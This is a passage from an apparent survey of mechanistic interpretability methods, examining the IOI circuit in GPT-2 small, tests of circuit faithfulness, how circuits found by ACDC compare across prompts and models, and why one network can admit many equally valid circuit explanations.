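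All 26 heads pass the minimality test. With all the S-Inhibition Heads removed, for example, the circuit's logit difference is 0.24, and restoring a single one raises it to between 0.43 and 1.01. The effect for heads 9.0 and 11.9 is only 0.04, about 1% of the original logit difference.

### Claims about parts and claims about the algorithm

Wang and colleagues make several claims at once when they say that their circuit implements the three-step algorithm. Some are about parts of the network, namely which heads and connections do the task on sentences from the templates.

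| Claim about the parts | What would refute it | What the 2022 tests found |
|---|---|---|
| The 26 heads are enough for the task | The logit difference collapses when the other heads carry average values | 87% of it remains |
| They are all the heads that the model uses | The circuit and the model respond differently to the same knockouts | Gaps of up to 3.09 |
| Every head is needed | Removing some head never matters | Each head has an effect of at least 1% after some knockout |
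| The connections in the diagram carry the information | The task fails when only those connections carry it | Patching separate paths had the expected effects, but no test covered all the connections together |

The remaining claims concern what the heads compute.

| Claim about the algorithm | What would refute it | What the 2022 tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover Heads copy the name they attend to | Their weights favour other tokens | The name is in the top five over 95% of the time |
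| S-Inhibition Heads pass on the position and identity of the repeated name | Changing either one in their output has no effect | Both have an effect, and position has the larger one |
| Duplicate Token and Induction Heads supply the position | Changing the position in their output has no effect | The effect is at least 88% as large as for the S-Inhibition Heads |
| The network discards every repeated name | It still chooses correctly when both names occur twice | It chooses correctly on about 77% of such sentences |

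Raising the faithfulness score from 87% to 100% would not change any result in the second table.

### Later tests of the parts

The automated search ACDC supports part of the list. Conmy and colleagues report a run that found nine heads, all of them among the 26 and from three of the seven classes, and they say these nine are sufficient for the task. They also wrote the published circuit as a graph of 1,041 edges, which had a logit difference of 3.24, or 79% of the model's 4.11.

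The IOI circuit failed all three statistical tests that Shi and colleagues devised. Miller and colleagues showed that its score depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the network.

One of the circuit's discoverers later tested it with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with their values on other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this shouldn't matter. The scrubbed model kept about 50% of the logit difference when the hypothesis allowed every path through the MLPs, and about 22% when it restricted those paths. The average logit differences were 1.85 and 0.83, with a standard deviation of 2.1 across prompts, so the scrubbed model probably gave the wrong name a higher logit on many prompts.

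Two differences between the tests probably account for much of the drop from 87%. Scrubbing replaces activations with values from single inputs instead of averages, which disrupts the model more. It also tests paths as well as heads. In the 2022 test, a Name Mover Head could read the output of an Induction Head at S2 directly, a connection that isn't in the diagram and that scrubbing blocks. The result is therefore mainly evidence against the claim about connections. The researcher who ran the scrubbing test still thought the circuit was one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but concluded that many other paths matter too. The test used 100 prompts and was reported only in a forum comment, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the size of the drop.

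### Swapping the position and the name

The best evidence about the algorithm comes from an experiment that runs the model on one sentence but replaces the outputs of its four S-Inhibition Heads with their outputs on another. The second sentence can differ in which of the two positions holds the repeated name, in who the repeated person is, or in both. In the table, the first sentence has the names in the order Mary, John, John, and the logit difference is Mary's score minus John's. The names are examples, and the figures are averages over many sentences.

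| Names in the sentence supplying the output | Position signal (P) | Name signal (N) | Logit difference | 2.31·P + 0.99·N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | Original (1) | Original (1) | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | Original (1) | Unrelated (0) | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Original (1) | Reversed (−1) | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John, Mary, John | Reversed (−1) | Original (1) | −0.99 | −1.32 |
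| Bob, Alice, Bob | Reversed (−1) | Unrelated (0) | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary, John, Mary | Reversed (−1) | Reversed (−1) | −3.16 | −3.30 |

The S-Inhibition Heads pass on both the repeated name and its position. Replacing their output with output from "John, Mary, John" makes the model prefer John, even though John is still the repeated name, so the heads must pass on more than the name. Replacing it with output from "John, Mary, Mary" halves the logit difference, even though the repeated name is in the same position, so they must pass on more than the position. The formula in the last column, which Wang and colleagues fitted to the results, has an average error of about 7% of the original logit difference. Reversing the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9 whatever the name signal is, so the two effects are roughly additive.

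The formula is a small causal model with an output and two intermediate variables: who the repeated person is and where their name appeared earlier. The three-step algorithm produces a list of repeated names without separating these variables, so it makes no prediction for sentences like "John, Mary, Mary", where the position signal favours one answer and the name signal the other. The swaps support the two-variable model, with both variables aligned to the combined output of the four heads. They don't show which directions in that output encode each variable, because the researchers replaced all of it at once.

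Similar swaps on the earlier heads show where the position signal comes from. Changing the position in the output of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition Heads, while changing only the names had less than 8%. The S-Inhibition Heads presumably get the name from S2 itself, since they attend there. The exact form of the position signal is still unclear, but Wang and colleagues suspect that it encodes the distance between S1 and S2, because lengthening the start of the sentence made almost no difference (3.56 before and 3.57 after).

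These experiments test only signals that the researchers thought of in advance. *Input swap graphs*, also by one of the circuit's discoverers, avoids this limitation. For one head at a time, its method swaps the head's input between every pair of about a hundred sentences, then groups the sentences that can replace each other with little change in the model's predictions. For the Name Mover Head 9.9, the groups matched the name of the indirect object. For that head's queries, and for the S-Inhibition Heads, they matched the order of the names. Among sentences with the same order, the groups for the S-Inhibition Heads partly matched the subject's name. These results agree with the earlier swaps, including on the greater weight of position.

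However, head 5.9 gave no clear groups, and the groups for the backup head 9.7 matched the subject's gender, which no step of the algorithm uses. The sentences used only five names, and the method came from someone who already knew the circuit. The result is therefore a useful check but not an independent replication.

### Three heads or twenty-six

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer. They took the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair repeat different names, so their answers differ. In each test, they replaced the chosen heads' output at the last token with the output from the other prompt. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer.

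In GPT-2 small, the smallest set of heads that succeeds more than 90% of the time has three heads. He et al. also checked all 144 heads and found that no single head or pair reaches this threshold. They then repeated the test on five models with the same architecture and training recipe but different random seeds. In each, exactly one pair of heads is enough. All six models choose the right name on 98.9% to 99.8% of prompts, so accuracy doesn't reveal the difference.

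The 26 heads have to do the task while every other head carries average values, whereas the three only have to redirect a network that is otherwise running normally. The swap test therefore doesn't show that the other 23 heads are unnecessary. The Duplicate Token Heads, for instance, still process the original sentence during that test. So the claim about the 26 heads is that they are enough for the task, while the claim about the three is that they carry one variable, the name that the answer depends on.

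Both counts depend on a threshold, and small samples can easily lead to mistakes. When He and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 prompts and accepted any set that seemed to clear the threshold, they accepted 38% of the sets whose true success rate was half a percentage point below it. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16%.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looks for directions in the activations instead of attention heads, in GPT-2 small, medium and large and in versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It identifies a low-dimensional part of the activations at S2 and another at END, removes them, and measures how well the model still separates the right name from the wrong one, using an AUC where chance is 0.5. Removing both parts reduced the AUC to 0.55 or less in every model. In GPT-2 small, removing only the part at S2 was enough (0.52), which fits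 a circuit in which the information about the repeat passes through S2. In the other five models, the same removal left an AUC of 0.76 to 0.88, so they probably have other routes. The study measured these AUCs on the same sentences it used to find the directions, which may make the method look better than it is.

Manipulating the chosen directions inverted the answer in all six models, but manipulating a single direction inverted it only partly in GPT-2 small and hardly at all in the others. We would expect this if the models pass on more than one signal, as in the two-variable causal model, but it doesn't show that the signals are position and name.

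### Sentences that repeat both names

The three-step algorithm fails when both names occur twice. If a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" comes between the two clauses, the algorithm discards both John and Mary and has no name left to output.

Wang and colleagues built sentences like this to test whether their circuit could help them find the model's weaknesses. GPT-2 small ranked the subject above the indirect object on 23.4% of them, compared with 0.7% without the added sentence, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead, so that it appeared three times, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

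The rise in errors is good evidence that repetition affects the model's predictions. But if the network discarded every repeated name, it would have no basis for choosing between these two and should be right about half the time. It was right on about 77% of the sentences, so the algorithm is at best a partial description here.

An informal test from 2026 found an even smaller effect. It used 128 matched pairs of prompts in which the two people go to a park. In one prompt of each pair, the park had the indirect object's name, as in "Mary Park", and in the other it had a neutral name like "Cedar Park". Using the indirect object's name lowered the logit difference by 0.23 on average, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point, to 94.5%. The Duplicate Token Heads attended from the extra "Mary" back to the earlier "Mary" about as strongly as they do for a repeated subject, but the S-Inhibition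 Heads still attended mainly to S2.

This suggests a different second step. The network may find the earlier mention of the name that appears at S2 and direct the Name Mover Heads' attention away from that mention, instead of discarding every repeated name. On the original templates, the two versions give the same answers because only the subject is repeated. The swap experiments don't distinguish them either. Only sentences outside the templates can, and the park sentences support the revised version.

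The revised version doesn't predict the extra errors on the sentences about Mary's good day. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-Inhibition Heads attend to both S2 and the second mention of Mary in those sentences. In the park test, two of these heads also shifted some attention towards the extra "Mary", though they still attended more to S2. So the heads seem to respond to more than one cue, and the balance may depend on how the extra name fits into the sentence. The park test measured attention without patching, so it can't show what the heads pass on or whether the same 26 heads are enough for these sentences.

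The model also departs from the algorithm on some ordinary sentences. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* covers all of the roughly nine million sentences that the original names, places and objects can form in one of the two name orders. The model preferred the subject in 1.348% of them. The errors are concentrated on particular names. The paper reports, for example, that the model fails in a large share of the sentences where the subject is Lisa and the indirect object is Katie. The algorithm treats all names alike, so it can't account for this. The subgraph might, if the 26 heads make the same mistakes when they run alone.

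### How the parts appear during training

The tests so far all use finished models. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, measured performance on the task during the training of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from many stages. They found that for a period the models choose the wrong name more often than the right one. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name on only 31.7% of prompts, although its general prediction error was falling throughout this period. Nine other training runs, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the initial weights, all had the same dip, with an average low point of 27.7%.

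Their explanation is that the heads that copy names develop before the heads that suppress the repeated one. On one set of prompts, they picked out heads whose output made the model's choice worse at the low point. On other prompts, they replaced that output with its average over sentences without a repeated name. This improved the logit difference in all four models they tested, by between 0.18 and 0.80. They then changed which name these heads read at S1, and the heads favoured the substituted name. This is good evidence that the heads copy names and don't just happen to raise the wrong answer.

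One head suppresses the repeated name more than any other in the mature 160-million-parameter model. At the low point, that head does almost nothing and gives the repeated mention less than 1% of its attention. In each of three models, Dahiya and Blondin copied the mature weights of the corresponding head into the early version. This one change produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the models make by the end of training.

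The role of the activations at S2 also changes during training. Overwriting them raised the logit difference by 0.95 at the low point but lowered it by 4.12 at the end of training. Random vectors had almost the same effect as values from another sentence, so the change comes from removing the original activations. *Detection Without Suppression* reports nearly the same figures for Pythia and finds that a simple probe can detect from the activations at S2 whether the name is a repeat. During the dip, the probe was 99% accurate, while the model chose the right name only 41% of the time. The probe was about 89% accurate on a model with random weights, so most of its success doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

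In terms of the three-step algorithm, the early model can find names and output one of them, but it doesn't yet discard the repeated one. Copying and suppression develop at different times, which is some evidence that the steps describe separate processes in the network, at least in Pythia. Some of the heads that matter at step 2,000 push towards the wrong answer, so under the subgraph reading, a circuit found at that stage would do a different job from one found in the finished model. Dahiya and Blondin saw similar reversals in two GPT-2 training runs and in OLMo, another language model with public checkpoints, but they don't assume that these models share one circuit.

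## When the two readings count circuits differently

Suppose two researchers each publish a circuit for the same task. Under the subgraph reading, the two circuits are the same if they have the same nodes and edges. Two searches rarely return identical circuits, so researchers usually measure how much the edge sets overlap, from 0 (no shared edges) to 1 (identical edge sets).

Under the abstraction reading, the researchers have found the same circuit if both subgraphs implement the same high-level causal model, whatever their edges.

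The OR network (A and B both compute x1 AND x2, and y = A OR B) has two circuits if we count subgraphs but only one if we count algorithms. The subgraph that keeps only A has the edges x1 → A, x2 → A and A → y. The subgraph that keeps only B has none of these edges, so the overlap is 0. But both subgraphs compute x1 AND x2 and pass the result to the output.

Anyone who counts algorithms also has to decide how detailed the causal model should be. Every subgraph that does a given task without error implements the trivial model with a single arrow from input to output, so at that level of detail they would all be the same circuit.

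### Different edges for the same copying task

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for cases like the OR network in trained language models. Their main task was copying. A prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in The Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models, and drew all the words in a prompt from one band. A control condition mixed the four bands, choosing common words more often. The bands had the same number of words and the same spread of word lengths, so they differed mainly in how rare the words were.

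They ran the search method ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran it three times for each model and condition, drawing new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Ablating the circuit's edges reduced accuracy to at most 0.44% in all five models.

| Model | Share of edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency | Cross-band interchange accuracy |
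|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 30.9% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% | 47% |
| Pythia-160m | 12.3% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% | 96% |
| Pythia-410m | 4.4% | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 98% |
| Pythia-1b | 9.1% | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% | 99% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 2.8% | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% | 97% |

The overlap columns could suggest that the models copy rare and common words differently. Circuits from the same frequency band overlap slightly more than circuits from different bands, a statistically reliable difference in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words are also bigger. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of common-word prompts right, while circuits from the two more common bands got 71.7% of rare-word prompts right.

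To test whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one band's circuit. Edges that did something special for rare words should help mostly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4b, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by an average of 0.733 on the other conditions, a transfer efficiency (the second gain divided by the first) of 97%. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.010.

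The band-specific edges were also unstable, with 87% to 93% appearing in only one of the three draws. Most band-specific edges ranked close to the cutoff on a separate measure of importance, so small changes in the prompts could easily affect whether ACDC kept them.

By themselves, however, the edges common to all five conditions recover 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions do much better, closing at least 99% of the remaining gap in the models above 70 million parameters.

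For the interchange tests, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the results for pairs from the same band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This is weaker evidence for a shared algorithm than the high rates suggest, because the best layer for the swap was late in the network (layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4b), where the vector may already contain the answer. Two different copying procedures could pass this test if they wrote the answer in the same format.

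The components in the shared core are better evidence about the algorithm. Heads that attend to the previous token are over-represented in the core of every model, and induction heads are over-represented in the cores of the three largest. In Pythia-1b, the core includes all the heads the researchers labelled as induction heads. These results fit the usual two-step account of how induction heads copy.

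One real difference between the bands is that the model's prediction settles on its final answer later for rare words, about 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. The full models show the same delay as the extracted circuits, though its cause is unclear.

### Keeping components or keeping connections

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that the way researchers run a circuit can hide differences between subgraphs. In *edge-level* evaluation, only the selected edges carry their normal values. In *source-level* evaluation, if a component has a selected edge, all its outgoing edges carry their normal values.

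For example, in the adding network (h1 = x1 + x2 + x3, h2 = x1 + x2 − x3, h3 = max(0, x1 − 10) and y = 1.5·h1 − 0.5·h2 + h3), ACDC with a threshold of 1 can delete the edges from x2 and x3 to h2. Edge-level evaluation then gives 8 on (1, 2, 3) instead of the full network's 9. Source-level evaluation gives 9, because x2 and x3 still have edges to h1 and so their edges to h2 are restored.

In the Pythia models, the edges common to all conditions reached accuracies of 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. A high source-level score is good evidence that a set of components is enough for the task, but little evidence about whether the listed connections are. Most circuit studies use the source-level test, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, who recommend treating its scores as an upper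 bound.

### Checking that the tests can find a difference

Negative results like these mean little unless the tests could have detected separate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by a cue at the start of the prompt. The model had to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of these, ablating the later attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised rule, while ablating the later MLPs did the reverse.

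The researchers then ran their whole procedure on those six models. Repeated searches for the same rule gave circuits with an overlap of 0.79 and almost perfect transfer. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (a transfer efficiency of −0.06). So the procedure can detect two mechanisms when they are as separate as these, though competing mechanisms in a pretrained model may be harder to distinguish.

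They repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, where a model has to choose between "is" and "are" when a nearer noun differs in number from the subject. Transfer efficiency between the bands was 94% to 99%, and edges found in at least three conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, so the size difference found on copying doesn't generalise beyond that task. In one model, Pythia-410m, the circuit had a small but statistically significant advantage on the band it came from. They did not run interchange tests on subject–verb agreement.

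The study covers one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation in the input. Its transfer test could have missed advantages smaller than 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions together, so two bands that used the same edge at different positions would look alike.

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why circuits may vary. The search may be unstable, several subgraphs may be sufficient, or the model may contain several independent routes to the answer, as the OR network does. Their results support the first two explanations but are inconclusive about the third. To test for independent routes, researchers would have to ablate several circuits together.

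### One task served by several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which a search returns one circuit for examples that the model handles in different ways. They mixed addition in equal parts with *entity binding*, a task in which a prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They searched for a single circuit in the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, always keeping the top 5% of edges.

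| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does each task at least as well as the separate circuit for that task. This is because nearly all its edges occur in the separate circuits: 28% in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. A researcher who knew only that the mixed circuit had high faithfulness would have no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms.

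Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. For each of four tasks, they wrote variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant still worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. No pair from addition or sequence copying failed in both directions, so rewording a task doesn't always lead to a different circuit.

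Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different frequency bands transferred broadly with an overlap of 0.37. The two studies used different models, tasks and circuit sizes, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but no fixed amount of overlap seems to separate interchangeable circuits from the rest.

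A failed transfer is good evidence that two subgraphs do different jobs, but it doesn't show that they use different algorithms. A network could have one copying unit for common words and a duplicate for rare ones. The circuit for common words would fail on rare words, even though both units follow the same procedure. Deciding whether the algorithms differ would require a causal model for each variant and interchange interventions on its variables.

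Rai and colleagues propose computing edge scores for each example, clustering examples with similar scores, and then finding a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ and test them by checking how well each circuit works on the other clusters.

### What researchers compare

The result of a comparison also depends on which parts researchers compare and how they select them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. They compared a normal network with one whose training forced 75% of its weights to zero.

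The lists of the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each network had an average overlap of 0.67 on cases that both networks got right. But many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by the heads' position in its list, which favours the same head numbers in both networks. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.16, close to the random baseline of 0.155.

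Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes, so head 15 in one trained network need not do the same job as head 15 in another. The subgraph reading gives a clear test of whether two circuits in the same network are the same. But to compare circuits between networks, researchers first have to match up the components, most naturally by what each component computes.

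Sheng and Fu also show that "the circuit" can refer to several different objects. They extracted a compact set of components that preserves the prediction, a wider graph that adds the parts feeding those components, and a graph that keeps the loss under a fixed limit. They recommend that a study state:

- which of these graphs it reports, and whether a head's query and key count as one node or two;
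- the extraction rule and the threshold;
- how it scores components and breaks ties;
- the random baseline;
- the level at which it compares circuits, such as heads or connections;
- any control experiments that limit the interpretation.

In one of their experiments, a structural difference did matter. The circuits for proofs that combine several rules contained components missing from the circuits for the individual rules. When Sheng and Fu ablated these extra components in the sparse network, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5% or higher.

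### One subgraph that fits several algorithms

A single subgraph can also fit several algorithms. The eight edges that ACDC keeps in the adding network fit the S model (S = X1 + X2 and Y = S + 2·X3), but they also fit a model that starts by adding all three digits:

P = X1 + X2 + X3 and Y = P + X3

In the network, h1 equals P, and half the difference between h1 and h2 equals x3. A researcher can therefore change P alone by setting h1 to P's new value and changing h2 by the same amount as h1. The base input is (1, 2, 3), where h1 is 6 and h2 is 0, and the source input is (4, 1, 0).

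| Variable swapped | Value on the base | Value on the source | New h1 | New h2 | Network's output | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| P | 6 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 8 | 8 |

Changing S and changing P produce different outputs, and each model correctly predicts the output of its own change. Both models also match the network on all million pairs of digit inputs. The models don't contradict each other, because the two changes are different edits to the hidden layer.

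Any number c gives a model that works, with V = X1 + X2 + c·X3 and Y = V + (2 − c)·X3. Setting c to 0 gives the S model, and setting it to 1 gives the P model. Swapping V between the same two inputs gives 11 − 3c in both the network and the model. So the single subgraph fits infinitely many algorithms, all of which give the same output on every input.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

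Méloux and colleagues counted how often this happens in trained networks small enough for a computer to list every subgraph. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can build XOR from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it can compute "a or b" and "a and b" and check that only the first is true, or it can compute "a but not b" and "b but not a" and check whether either is true. Allowing three levels of AND, OR and negation gives 56 different formulas for XOR.

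The researchers ran each subgraph by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they counted the ways to label its units with logic gates consistent with the units' activations. They found 45,543 labellings in total, an average of 535.8 per subgraph.

They also started from the algorithms and looked for places in the network that carried the intermediate values. They tested only two algorithms, and both fit. Together, the two had 159 alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, not counting those already included in a broader alignment.

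Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of labelled subgraphs rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled subgraph, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, possibly because less of the network was spare.

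The networks were tiny, but the problem also appeared in a bigger one trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The researchers searched only its last few layers, which have three units each, and found 3,209 subgraphs that reproduced what those layers do.

These totals include explanations that differ only in location, because Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. In the OR network, A alone and B alone would count as incompatible, although the algorithm is the same. The 45,543 labelled subgraphs also had to match only the network's outputs and their own activations. Some would probably fail if a researcher changed their units while the rest of the network was running. The 159 alignments are stronger evidence, because they passed interchange tests.

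### Choosing among explanations or keeping them all

One response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may only need to help people predict or control a system. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which use different quantities but predict the same experimental results.

This works well for S and P. There is no clear answer to whether the adding network "really" adds two digits or three first, because each hidden unit already combines all three. But accepting every explanation that passes a weak test is riskier. In the OR network, the subgraph with only A is perfectly faithful, but it wrongly implies that turning A off will turn off the output.

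Another response is to require more of an explanation. The simplest requirement is to prefer the smallest explanation, but Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't single out one in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They see more promise in causal abstraction, which would require researchers to account for all of the network's states and give causal reasons for leaving anything out. In the OR network, this requirement rules out A alone and B alone but allows both S and P, since both models account for everything in the hidden layer that affects the output on digits.

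Other reasonable requirements do choose between S and P, but they disagree about which is better:

- If a variable should equal the value of a single unit, P is better, because h1 equals P on every input and no unit equals S.
- If the alignment must be a rotation of h1 and h2, only S passes.
- If a swap should always leave the hidden layer in a state that some digit input produces, S is better. Swapping S always does, while swapping P fails to do so for 99,000 of the million pairs. For example, copying P from (0, 0, 0) into (1, 2, 3) leaves the hidden layer as if x1 + x2 were −3.

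The case for S seems slightly stronger, because keeping to ordinary states matters if a researcher wants to know how the network normally behaves. But which states are ordinary depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If negative inputs were allowed, the network could reach states that otherwise require an intervention.

Researchers can also report a whole class of equivalent circuits. For algorithms, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if and only if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, S and P are not equivalent, even though the adding network implements both. For example, one network has a single hidden unit, u = x1 + x2, and outputs u + 2·x3, with x3 connected directly to the output. Copying u from (4, 1, 0) into (1, 2, 3) gives 11, as the S model predicts,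 and the hidden unit doesn't carry P. In a second network, the hidden unit is v = x1 + x2 + x3 and the output is v + x3. Copying v between the same inputs gives 8, and the hidden unit doesn't carry S.

The definition still depends on which alignments are allowed, and the classes would lose their meaning if every alignment counted.

Reporting a class of subgraphs requires running the search more than once. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a published circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They found that the exact effect of patching an edge varies widely between prompts, and that the faster gradient-based methods add errors of their own. As a result, small changes in the prompts or settings lead to very different circuits. They recommend repeating the search on resampled datasets and reporting how much the circuits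 vary.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most of them select. This raised the accuracy of their circuits by about five percentage points. Majority voting is a sensible way to remove noise, but it can also remove real alternatives. If a search of the OR network keeps A on some runs and B on others, a majority vote over three runs returns only one of them, and keeping the edges common to every run may return nothing. Combining the edges from all the runs would recover both units, but in a large model it would also keep the noise. To distinguish a real alternative from noise, a researcher could ablate the two candidate circuits separately and then together. In the OR network, only ablating both changes the output.
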